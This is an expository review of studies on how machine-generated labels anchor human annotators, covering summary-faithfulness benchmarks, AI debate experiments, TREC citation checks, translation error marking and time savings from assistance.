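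In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators label the parts of speech in 50 sentences by hand. The annotators later did the same sentences again, correcting the output of a 96.4% accurate tagger for half of them and an 81.6% accurate tagger for the other half. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.947 by hand, 0.983 with the more accurate tagger and 0.944 with the less accurate one, so starting from the same labels did not automatically raise agreement.

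The effect on accuracy differed between the two people:

| Annotator | Good tagger: by hand → assisted | Poor tagger: by hand → assisted |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.1% → 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator | 94.1% → 97.1% | 94.6% → 95.2% |

The weaker annotator improved even with a tagger that was much less accurate than they were. The stronger annotator did no better with the good tagger and lost more than two points with the poor one. The mistakes behind that loss were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when working by hand.

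The stronger annotator's mistakes were also less random and more systematic with the tagger than without it. In particular, this annotator labelled past participles as adjectives, as the good tagger often did. The samples are small, about 500 words for each tagger, and the annotators had seen the sentences before. But the results show how agreement can rise when one person's accuracy improves and another's does not.

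*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports the fullest test of this kind. Five MIT students with months of training and practice labeled 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Their task included parsing, which means identifying the word that each word depends on and the relation between the two.

For each sentence, one student labelled the words from scratch and a second corrected those labels. A third and a fourth each corrected the output of a different parser. None of the reviewers knew whether the labels came from a person or a parser. They also had to mark every word as approved or changed, which made it harder to skip a label.

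Even so, the corrected labels stayed close to the output of whichever parser produced the first draft. The Turbo and RBG parsers each matched 82% of the labels people made from scratch. Turbo matched 89% of the labels a reviewer made by correcting Turbo's output, and RBG matched 88% of those made by correcting RBG's. Each parser also matched 84% to 85% of the labels based on the other's output, presumably because the two have some tendencies in common.

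The fifth student then judged the disagreements without knowing where the labels came from. Depending on the parser and the type of label, the judges preferred the human version in 57% to 64% of cases. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases when a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser had proposed, but in only 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the label. The harm from accepting a machine's labels depends on how likely they are to be right.

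Berzak and colleagues measured agreement only without a parser, because they thought that two people editing the same parser output could produce "spurious agreement". When two students labelled news sentences from scratch, they agreed on 88% of words, and an independent review of each version raised this to 90%. Review can therefore raise agreement even when annotators don't start from the same answer.

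Some later evidence is positive. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2022) compared fully manual labels for Czech grammar with labels that people made by correcting a highly accurate parser. The corrected labels were more consistent and no worse in quality. Grammar is an easier case than faithfulness here, because every word needs a label and all the evidence is in one sentence.

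More recent work with LLMs has found a similar rise in agreement on a related task, topic labelling. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had groups of five people choose topics for quotes from community discussions. Groups unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they saw no suggestions, and 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that showing several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises measures of agreement.

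The suggestions also varied in prominence. When the interface listed the same labels below the quote without highlighting them, the share of labels that all five annotators chose was as low as 28%. Highlighting the labels gave annotators no new information about the quote, so the extra agreement probably didn't come from a better understanding of it.

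## Do annotators copy the machine's mistakes, and does showing both sides prevent it?

The expert check that put the balanced accuracy of UniSumEval's labels at 80% also offers evidence that annotators copied the machine's mistakes. For *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min and colleagues recruited two postgraduate specialists in language processing, who relabelled 624 sentences from UniSumEval and 624 from the newer MSumBench and discussed their decisions until they agreed.

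At that accuracy, if UniSumEval's annotators passed 96% of the faithful sentences, for example, they would have caught only 64% of the errors. Of the labels the experts judged wrong, 95.31% matched Claude 2.1's label. Min and colleagues conclude that most of these mistakes came from annotators "blindly endorsing" the machine's decisions.

### Is a matching mistake a copied mistake?

Each label is either "error" or "no error", so when a wrong human label matches the machine's, the machine was wrong too. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, Claude 2.1 would be wrong on those sentences about as often as on any others. The amount by which 95% exceeds Claude 2.1's overall error rate is therefore what matters.

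Min and colleagues report neither that rate nor the number of wrong labels, but a rough estimate is possible. The smallest count that gives 95.31% is 61 of 64 wrong labels. The other 3 must come from annotators changing a correct machine label. Annotators changed 4% of labels across UniSumEval, which is about 25 in a sample of this size, so about 22 of the changes would be corrections.

| Inferred counts for 624 UniSumEval sentences | Final label right | Final label wrong |
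|---|---|---|
| Annotators kept the machine's label | 538 | 61 |
| Annotators changed the machine's label | 22 | 3 |

On these figures, Claude 2.1 was wrong on 83 sentences (61 + 22), or 13%. If human mistakes were unrelated to the model's, about 13% of them would match its label, but 95% did. Annotators also kept 61 of its 83 wrong labels, an over-reliance rate of 73%. The published percentage may instead count individual judgments, three per sentence, in which case 122 of 128 would fit. Claude 2.1's error rate would then be about 10% and over-reliance about 64%, but the conclusion would be the same.

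Some human mistakes would match the machine's even without copying if people and machines tend to fail in the same direction. For example, if Claude 2.1 missed half of all unfaithful sentences and every human mistake was also a miss, half of the human mistakes would match the machine's by chance, still far below 95%.

Hard sentences are a more serious alternative explanation, because they may mislead both the annotator and the machine. Suppose a tenth of sentences are so hard that a person and the machine each misjudge 90% of them, but only 1% of the rest. Even without copying, 82% of the person's mistakes would match the machine's. But two people working independently would then share most of their mistakes too, and if they flagged about 9% of sentences, the alpha between them would be nearly 0.8. Alpha was 0.28 when UniSumEval's annotators saw highlights but no label. Difficulty alone is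 therefore a poor explanation, and annotators probably did adopt many of Claude 2.1's mistakes.

A few of these mistakes may be fair readings of ambiguous wording. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should identify such wording before they judge faithfulness.

"Blindly" also goes beyond the evidence. An annotator may have read Claude 2.1's rationale, looked up the passage and found the argument convincing. The 95.31% figure includes any such cases along with any where the annotator clicked "agree" without reading, and it is almost the same as the share of all labels that matched the machine's, 96%. In the reconstruction, about 90% of the machine's labels that annotators kept were right, as were 88% of those they changed. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only 25 changes, but these figures don't suggest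 that annotators were good at spotting the labels that needed changing.

Annotators who copy the machine's mistakes may still be no less accurate than they would be alone. The re-check had no unassisted group, but the agreement figures allow a guess at unassisted accuracy. By the earlier calculation, if people's mistakes were unrelated, one annotator with only highlights would have a balanced accuracy of about 76%, and a majority vote of three would reach about 80%. The assisted labels scored 80%, but Min and colleagues do not say whether they scored individual judgments or majority votes. Either way, Claude 2.1's label and rationale would have more than doubled agreement while adding at most a few points of accuracy.

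### How MSumBench presents both sides

To make copying less likely, Min and colleagues gave MSumBench's annotators a case for each answer. They used one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, in three roles, each with its own prompt:

1. The Advocate assumes that the summary sentence is faithful and cites numbered source sentences that support it.
2. The Skeptic assumes that the same sentence is unfaithful, cites numbered source sentences against it and names an error type.
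3. The Adjudicator reads the source and both arguments, checks whether the evidence is accurate and whether the arguments follow the definition of faithfulness, and writes a short report with a tentative label.

Annotators see the source text, both arguments, the report and the tentative label, and then decide.

For the earlier summary sentence "The library stands beside the park", the Advocate might cite the source sentence that mentions both places and argue that the summary only rephrases it. The Skeptic might cite the same sentence and object that the library is *inside* the park. If the Adjudicator wrongly sides with the Advocate, the annotator sees "no error", as in UniSumEval, but also sees the Skeptic's objection and the number of the source sentence that resolves the disagreement.

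The format may also help with claims that the source never mentions. Both prompts require at least one citation, even when nothing fits well. The Advocate would have to cite the closest sentence it could find for the claim that the library was the first to lend books online. An annotator who sees that even this sentence is irrelevant has some reason to suspect that the claim is unsupported.

Assigning a model a position can help it find errors it would otherwise miss. Koupaee and colleagues found that LLMs that overlook an error can often explain it correctly once told that the summary is unfaithful. They used this finding in MADISSE, an automatic evaluator in which copies of a model start from opposite positions and debate for several rounds. Min and colleagues cite MADISSE as an inspiration.

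The drawback is that the Skeptic objects to every sentence, including the faithful ones, so an objection alone isn't evidence of an error. The Adjudicator is meant to filter out weak objections, such as complaints about a fair paraphrase. Its prompt favours passing sentences. Seven of its eight guidelines describe things a faithful sentence may do, such as leaving out details, using broader terms or drawing reasonable implications (one of the seven is an exact repeat). This should reduce false alarms about omissions, which were common among TofuEval's linguists. It could also lead the Adjudicator to excuse real errors, and because the Adjudicator and the Skeptic are the same model, both may miss a subtle one.

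Min and colleagues stopped after one round because they thought more rounds would give annotators too much to read. Their prompts give the Advocate and the Skeptic only the source and the summary, so neither responds to the other's argument. This makes the exchange more like two separate statements than a debate, and Min and colleagues list "dynamic rebuttals" among their ideas for future work.

### Higher accuracy without higher agreement

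MSumBench's labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.83% in the expert re-check, nearly 13 points above UniSumEval's. But its annotators agreed slightly less, with an alpha of only 0.58 (0.55 for English and 0.61 for Chinese) against UniSumEval's 0.60. UniSumEval's average includes some easy kinds of text that MSumBench lacks. On the six kinds that both cover, UniSumEval's alpha averages 0.55, the same as MSumBench's for English.

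Accuracy and agreement together are more informative than either figure alone. The expected alphas below come from the earlier formula for unrelated mistakes, α = (2b − 1)². Majority votes are more accurate than individual annotators, so if the experts' figures describe majority votes, the expected alpha is lower than the one shown.

| | UniSumEval | MSumBench |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy in the expert re-check | 80% | 93% |
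| Expected alpha, if that is the accuracy of individual annotators | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Expected alpha, if that is the accuracy of a majority of three | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| Measured alpha | 0.60 | 0.58 |

UniSumEval's annotators agreed far more than their accuracy can explain, as we would expect if they shared a source of mistakes. MSumBench's measured alpha lies between the two expected values, so shared mistakes aren't needed to explain it, but the comparison is too crude to rule them out.

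Another result suggests that MSumBench's annotators did not simply copy the model's verdicts. Min and colleagues tested four LLMs as automatic evaluators and compared their faithfulness scores with the finished human labels. Llama-3.1-70B, the model whose verdicts the annotators had seen, had the lowest correlation, at 0.55 for English and 0.41 for Chinese. The others ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 for English and from 0.52 to 0.59 for Chinese. The test did not use the three-role procedure, so Llama's labels may have differed from those the annotators saw. Even so, heavy copying should have given Llama an advantage.

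The evidence against UniSumEval was the share of its wrong labels that matched the machine's. Min and colleagues do not report this share for MSumBench. It might also be around 95%, with fewer wrong labels overall because the Adjudicator was right more often than Claude 2.1. In that case, better machine labels would explain the improvement, and the opposing arguments might have contributed little.

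### What else differed between the datasets

Almost everything changed at once in this comparison. A fair test would give annotators the same sentences and help from the same model, and show them one side or both at random.

| | UniSumEval | MSumBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the help | Claude 2.1 | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Average length of the English sources | 2,092 words | 1,360 words |
| Choice of texts | Only texts where Claude 2.1 had found an error in a summary | 25 per subject area, without that filter |
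| Languages | English | English and Chinese, with the Chinese summaries translated into English for annotators |
| Attention checks | 20% of tasks | About 5–10% of each set of judgments |

The shorter sources could explain part of the gain. Government reports in MSumBench's English half average 3,401 words, just over half the average for those in UniSumEval.

MSumBench also includes some very poor summaries. One of its eight summarizers, an older model called mT5, scored only 12% on faithfulness in English and 25% in Chinese, while UniSumEval's weakest summarizer averaged about 80%. An annotator hardly needs help to see that a summary is about something else, and catching such errors raises balanced accuracy as much as catching subtle ones. Worker selection does not explain the improvement, however, since MSumBench accepted Mechanical Turk workers with a 90% approval rating and 500 completed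 tasks, half as many tasks as UniSumEval required.

Chance is a smaller concern, because it is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 13 points. Min and colleagues chose 624 sentences to get a margin of error of five points, but that calculation applies to a simple percentage. Half of balanced accuracy depends only on the unfaithful sentences. Annotators marked 9.2% of UniSumEval's sentences as errors, and at that rate the sample would contain about 57. Each missed error would then lower balanced accuracy by 0.9 points, ten times as much as a false alarm, and the margin of error would be roughly six points either way.

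All five of UniSumEval's authors are among MSumBench's nine, so they were criticizing their own earlier work, but they also had a new method to promote. In a separate comparison of key facts, they hid from the two experts which dataset each list came from. MSumBench describes no such precaution for the faithfulness labels. An expert who knew which labels came from the new method, or who could see the Adjudicator's verdict, might have judged MSumBench more favorably.

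### When has debate helped human judges?

Experiments on related tasks have the comparison groups that MSumBench lacks. Most of them study *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a person picks one. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is wrong about half the time.

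The experiment most like MSumBench's single round found no benefit from showing people arguments for both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave Mechanical Turk workers 90 seconds to answer a two-choice question on a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers also saw short passages that human writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw those passages with a written argument for each answer. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not, and workers did best with the passages alone. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments.

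The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per decision. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with passages alone and 72.2% with passages, arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. When judges had little incentive to abstain, those who saw arguments were confidently wrong more often than those who saw only passages.

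Debate did much better when judges could not read the source. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but hid the story from the judges. The debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read and quote it, and software marked which quotes were genuine. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate, close to the 89% that an earlier study reported for people who could read the whole text.

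Two newer experiments used factual claims that many people already have mistaken beliefs about. In both, judges answered once before seeing any argument, so we can see who changed their mind.

| Experiment | Could judges read the source? | Did the sides answer each other? | Accuracy without → with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | For 90 seconds | No | No improvement |
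| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | For up to five minutes | Yes, once | 74.8% → 72.2% |
| Khan and colleagues | No, only quotes | Yes, over three rounds | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | No, only what debaters cited | Yes, over three rounds | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | No | Yes, over three rounds | 41.3% → 57.6% |

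Debate therefore helped when the debaters could answer each other and had information that the judges lacked. In MSumBench, as in the first Parrish experiment, the debaters cannot answer each other. Whether they have information that the annotators lack depends on the text. An annotator can easily read all of a 240-word booking conversation, so the arguments add little information. With a 3,400-word report, a worker paid by the task may in practice know only the cited sentences, much like Khan and colleagues' judges.

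Rahman and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how wrong advice affects people. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions on COVID-19 claims, with GPT-4o arguing both sides in debates and one side in consultancy. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept the right answer. Judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. An opposing argument seems to protect people who start with the right answer. MSumBench's Skeptic is meant to do the same for an annotator who sees a wrong "no error" label.

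These experiments overstate the danger of a single label because their adviser was wrong about half the time. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong advisers, so we can estimate the effect of a better one. If people had reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their final accuracy would have been about 79%, compared with 70% after a debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched the debate. Many LLM evaluators are more accurate than that across all sentences, but not on the unfaithful ones, where annotators most need help. A single label may therefore give better overall accuracy while two-sided help catches more errors.

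Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Judges' accuracy started below 50% because the researchers had recruited about half of them for their false beliefs. Debate raised it to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it changed little, from 51.25% to 48.75%. Combining independent judgments in a confidence-weighted vote gave the best results, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. These results favor having three people judge each sentence separately, as was done in both summary datasets.

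Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate makes AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and none of three small open models improved significantly. The tentative label from MSumBench's Adjudicator is therefore not necessarily better because it came after two arguments. MSumBench could have given annotators the arguments and source sentence numbers without the label, and in the first Parrish experiment it was the pointers to the source that helped.

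## Do people judge differently when the machine's label is shown first?

Neither UniSumEval nor MSumBench reports how its annotators would have judged the same sentences without a machine label. The closest comparison comes from checking whether a cited passage supports a sentence in a generated answer. This task resembles judging faithfulness, except that the assessor reads one short passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters, instead of a whole source.

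### Citation checks with and without a label

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports on citation checks of answers from 45 entries to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's trained assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose "full support", "partial support" or "no support". On 22 topics they worked unassisted and made 6,742 judgements. On 14 other topics they first saw the label from OpenAI's GPT-4o, without a rationale, and made 4,165 judgements.

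Unassisted assessors chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time, and assisted assessors did so 72% of the time. With assistance, "no support" verdicts fell from 34.7% to 30.7%, which moved the assessors closer to GPT-4o, a more lenient judge.

The two conditions used different topics, so topic difficulty could also explain this apparent anchoring. If the 14 assisted topics were easier, people and GPT-4o would have agreed more often on them anyway. GPT-4o's labels offer a partial check, because it worked the same way in both conditions. It found no support for 18.0% of sentences on the unassisted topics and 19.0% on the assisted ones. If the citations had been better on the assisted topics, the share of sentences GPT-4o found unsupported should have fallen, as the assessors' share did.

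GPT-4o used "partial support" less on the assisted topics (32% of labels against 36%), and people disagree with it most about that label. Readers can use the published counts to compare the conditions one label at a time.

| GPT-4o's label | Unassisted assessors chose the same label | Assisted assessors chose the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
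| No support | 76% | 84% |
| All labels | 56% | 72% |

If assisted assessors had agreed with each type of label as often as unassisted assessors did, their overall agreement with GPT-4o would have been 57%. The different mix of labels therefore explains only about one of the 16 extra percentage points. But GPT-4o may also have been right more often on the assisted topics, and with only 14 of them, a few unusual ones could have affected the result. To settle the question, the organizers would have had to assign the same sentences to both conditions.

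The label seems to have made the most difference in doubtful cases. Agreement with GPT-4o rose most on "partial support", but outright contradictions did not become rarer. When GPT-4o chose "full support", assessors chose "no support" about 13% of the time in both conditions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors who saw GPT-4o's label tended to agree with it unless the mistake was obvious.

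TREC did not repeat the comparison the next year. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report that either NIST's assessors or a language model judged support, with no condition in which the model assisted the assessors. The organizers of another TREC task kept language models out of the human annotation of short reports to avoid bias, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026).

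### Who was right when they disagreed?

Moving closer to GPT-4o's labels would improve people's judgments if those labels were usually right. To check this, Thakur and colleagues sampled 15 disagreements per topic, and an independent assessor judged 537 of these cases from scratch. On the unassisted topics, the independent assessor agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%. On the assisted topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. In the remaining cases, the independent assessor chose the third label.

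Some of the original assessors' mistakes came from careless reading. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying two celebrities were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Others overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, or approved a claim that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists or ignoring the end of a sentence.

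If the independent assessor was always right, GPT-4o was more accurate than the unassisted assessors by roughly 9 percentage points (the 44% of cases in dispute multiplied by the difference between 51% and 31%), but more accurate than the assisted assessors by only about 4. The label may therefore have helped the assisted assessors, but this estimate depends on one other person's opinion, and that person disagreed with both sides fairly often.

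The re-check also can't show how many labels were wrong in total, because it left out every case in which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. These cases made up 72% of the assisted judgements. If a tenth of them were wrong, the re-check missed about 300 errors. Anchoring increases the number of missed errors, because when an assessor adopts a wrong label from GPT-4o, the case counts as an agreement and isn't re-checked.

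The expert re-check of UniSumEval avoided this problem by including sentences on which the annotators had agreed with Claude 2.1.

### The same documents with and without suggestions

A small experiment on another related task, topic labelling, avoids the main weakness of the TREC comparison. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India, using any of 20 topics. Each interview had about 44 paragraphs. Each expert labelled one interview unassisted and another with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers rotated the assignments so that each of the four interviews was labelled once with suggestions and once without.

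Agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It rose on all four interviews, though by very different amounts:

| Interview | Unassisted expert's agreement with GPT-4 | Assisted expert's agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The interviews were the same in both conditions, so easier material can't explain the rise. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. Their statistical test gives a very small p-value, but it treats 176 paragraphs as independent even though they came from only four people. The consistent direction across interviews is more convincing than the p-value.

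The experiment does not show how often the suggestions led experts into error, and some of the changes may have been improvements. Only one expert labelled each interview unassisted, so there is no independent answer to compare with and no measure of how closely two unassisted experts would have agreed.

The suggestions also affected what the experts looked for. In an earlier stage, the four had drawn up the list of topics from other interviews. The two who received GPT-4's list of 22 topics mostly grouped or removed its entries and ended up with 12, while the two who worked without it ended up with 27. After a discussion, all four agreed on 20 topics, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly even though it took up little of the text. In a faithfulness check, pre-marked errors could similarly lead people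 to miss errors that weren't marked.

### Warning people about anchoring

An obvious remedy is to warn annotators about the problem. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, a follow-up study in which six analysts assigned topics to sections of Missouri principals' school improvement plans. The analysts worked on some plans without assistance, some with suggestions, and the rest with both suggestions and an explicit instruction to be sceptical.

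| Condition | Agreement with the model | Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 54.6% | 0.57 |
| Suggestions | 73.4% | 0.71 |
| Suggestions with a warning | 71.4% | 0.69 |

The warning reduced agreement with the model by only 2 of the 19 points that the suggestions had added. With six analysts, even that difference could be noise. The order of the conditions is also a weakness. Everyone worked unassisted first, then with suggestions, then with suggestions plus the warning, so analysts may have formed habits in using the suggestions before they saw the warning.

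Akter and colleagues also compared how often analysts assigned each of the 13 topics, and found no significant difference between the conditions. They take this as a sign that analysts did not rely too heavily on the suggestions. This is weak evidence, because many individual labels can change without changing the totals. If suggestions lead an analyst to add "attendance" to one plan and remove it from another, the count stays the same. A faithfulness study would have the same problem if it compared only the overall percentage of sentences that annotators marked as errors.

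### Suggestions with planted mistakes

Researchers who know which suggestions are wrong can measure over-reliance directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 crowdworkers on a related task, checking figures against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A typical question gave a company's emissions for a year "according to the AI" and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared every suggestion by hand, modelling the errors on those of real language models. The experiment measures how well people check suggestions, but without an unassisted group it cannot measure how much the suggestions changed their answers.

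Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers counted only the last seven. Four of those came with a wrong suggested figure and three with a correct one, so accepting every suggestion would score 43% and rejecting every suggestion would score 57%. Participants averaged about 67%, only moderately better than they would have done by rejecting every suggestion without looking at the tables.

Their success depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that could be seen only by applying a rule from the instructions. Only 21% accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

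Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task:

- Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. These effects roughly cancelled, and accuracy was 68% against 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how people treated the later ones.
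- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. This did not improve accuracy.

The first result matters for faithfulness projects, where annotators often have to choose an error type or write an explanation when they mark an error, but do nothing extra when they pass a sentence. This makes "no error" the easier answer, and a machine label of "no error" gives annotators a second reason to choose it.

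Fewer than half of the participants had reported their attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier, but for those who had, attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did. People with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. It is unclear whether making people more sceptical would improve their work, because so many participants had not taken the survey and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. The small effect of the warning in Akter and colleagues' study suggests that a short instruction would not be enough to improve it.

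Evaluating translations is another related task, and it is closer to judging faithfulness because the annotator compares two texts. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review error marks made earlier by other people, an automatic system or the translators themselves. The reviewers did not know where the marks came from. For one document in each of two language pairs, the researchers added false marks on one or two randomly chosen words and rated each as a major error.

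The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Riley and colleagues had expected them to keep almost none. A few translators account for much of the total, including one who kept 78.8%. Half of the English–German translators kept 13.5% or less. These marks tested whether people accept false alarms, which UniSumEval's attention checks could not do. But the marks were random, like the sentences in those checks, so the results probably understate how many realistic false alarms people would accept.

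Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested what happens when the machine leaves an error unmarked. They inserted nonsense into some translations, such as a sentence about postponing a meeting that ended in "squirrels are never", and made sure the automatic marks did not cover it. Professional translators marked the nonsense 71% of the time when they had automatic marks for other errors, and 56% of the time without any. By this measure, machine help did not make them less attentive. But assisted translators scored the damaged version lower than the intact one in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unassisted translators.

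Zouhar and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was low. They found that translators edited as many marks at the end of the work as at the beginning, and kept fewer of the machine's marks just after a damaged translation (73%) than just before one (84%). However, their main results could also mean that the machine's marks strongly influenced translators. GPT-4, which made the automatic marks, marked 1.51 errors per translated segment. Assisted translators ended up with 1.63, and unassisted translators with 0.45. Assisted translators also gave lower overall scores, 76.7 against 81.8 out of 100, although they chose the scores without a suggestion.

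The machine may have found real errors that unassisted translators missed, or the translators may have kept marks they would not have made themselves. Nonsense sentences can't show which explanation is right, because the doubtful marks are the ones that matter. The assisted scores also ranked GPT-4's translations first, as GPT-4 did when it judged alone. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards systems built on the same model.

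### Does expertise protect people?

Expertise does not prevent anchoring. All four policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its suggestions, and some professional translators kept marks that researchers had placed at random. Expertise may still reduce anchoring, but none of these studies gave experts and novices the same task. Schroeder and colleagues, who studied crowdworkers, leave open whether domain experts would anchor less.

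Experts who accept many of a machine's suggestions are not always anchored by them. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied experts who record facts about attacks for the Global Terrorism Database. The experts used about 60% of the suggestions they saw from a small OpenAI model. When the suggestions were hidden, the experts' own answers still matched them more than 55% of the time. The two figures are measured differently, so the gap between them does not estimate anchoring, but they show that the experts would have chosen many of the suggested answers anyway. The experts were also selective, using 92% of suggestions for the country of an attack but only 40% for its exact location, which the model's instructions defined less clearly.

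Riley and colleagues provide the best evidence that experts can benefit from a machine's first attempt. Their translators kept only about 48% of the automatic marks unchanged, compared with over 60% of another person's marks and over 80% of their own. They marked roughly two new errors for each one the machine had marked. The researchers then compared the results with annotations that other translators had made and reviewed without machine help. In nearly every comparison, the assisted annotations matched these better than annotations made from scratch did. Shared suggestions can't explain the extra agreement, because only the assisted translators had seen the machine's marks.

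These translators regularly did this kind of annotation, and the task required them to look for additional errors. The policy experts knew their subject well but were labelling interviews with a list of topics they had just drawn up. That may explain part of the difference, though the two tasks are too different to be sure. The results for grammatical annotation also suggest that general skill is not enough, since Fort and Sagot's stronger annotator lost accuracy when correcting a poor tagger.

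Knowing the rules of the task probably helps more than knowing the subject. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most errors they could see by comparing numbers, but missed most errors that required applying a rule. A historian checking a summary of a history article may spot a wrong date but accept a wrong label because the project has an unusual rule about outside knowledge. The historian's knowledge could also hurt if it leads them to approve a true statement that isn't in the source, as some TREC assessors seem to have done.

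### When is checking faster than judging?

Assistance saves much less time on some tasks than on others. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) reports that when people labelled the roles that words play in a described situation, suggestions led to more complete annotation but no real gain in speed.

| Task | Source | Effect of assistance on time |
|---|---|---|
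| Assigning topics to interviews | Choi and colleagues | About 57% less time |
| Recording facts about attacks | Gu and colleagues | 25% less |
| Marking errors in translations | Zouhar and colleagues | 10% less per segment |
| Reviewing automatic error marks in translations | Riley and colleagues | 12% less for Chinese–English, 2% less for English–German |
| Finding topics in school plans | Akter and colleagues | No significant difference |
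| Labelling roles in sentences | *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* | No real difference |

The largest time saving is also the least certain. Choi and colleagues report that experts worked at 96 words a minute without suggestions and 225 with them, but these averages exclude one expert because of interruptions. That expert was faster without suggestions. With all four experts included, the time saving falls to about 39%. The other three worked between 18% and 280% faster with suggestions.

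Zouhar and colleagues emphasize a different figure, the time per marked error, which fell from 71 to 31 seconds. It fell mainly because the assisted translations had more than three times as many marks, most of which came from the machine. The time per segment is the better guide to how much time a project would save, and it fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

Annotators spend their time mainly on reading the evidence, deciding, and recording the decision. A machine label can shorten the last two, but someone who checks it properly still has to read the evidence. If a sentence takes ten minutes to judge, and eight of those are spent searching a long report, a label alone could save at most two minutes, or 20%. Annotators who save more than that are probably reading less.

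This explains why suggestions can help a lot with database entries, where the expert would otherwise have to write an answer in each field, but only a little with translation errors, where careful comparison takes most of the time. It does not explain why Akter and colleagues' analysts, who chose from a list of topics much like the policy experts, saved no significant time with suggestions shown without a warning. Some of them felt they had to compare the suggestions with their own judgement, which added a step.

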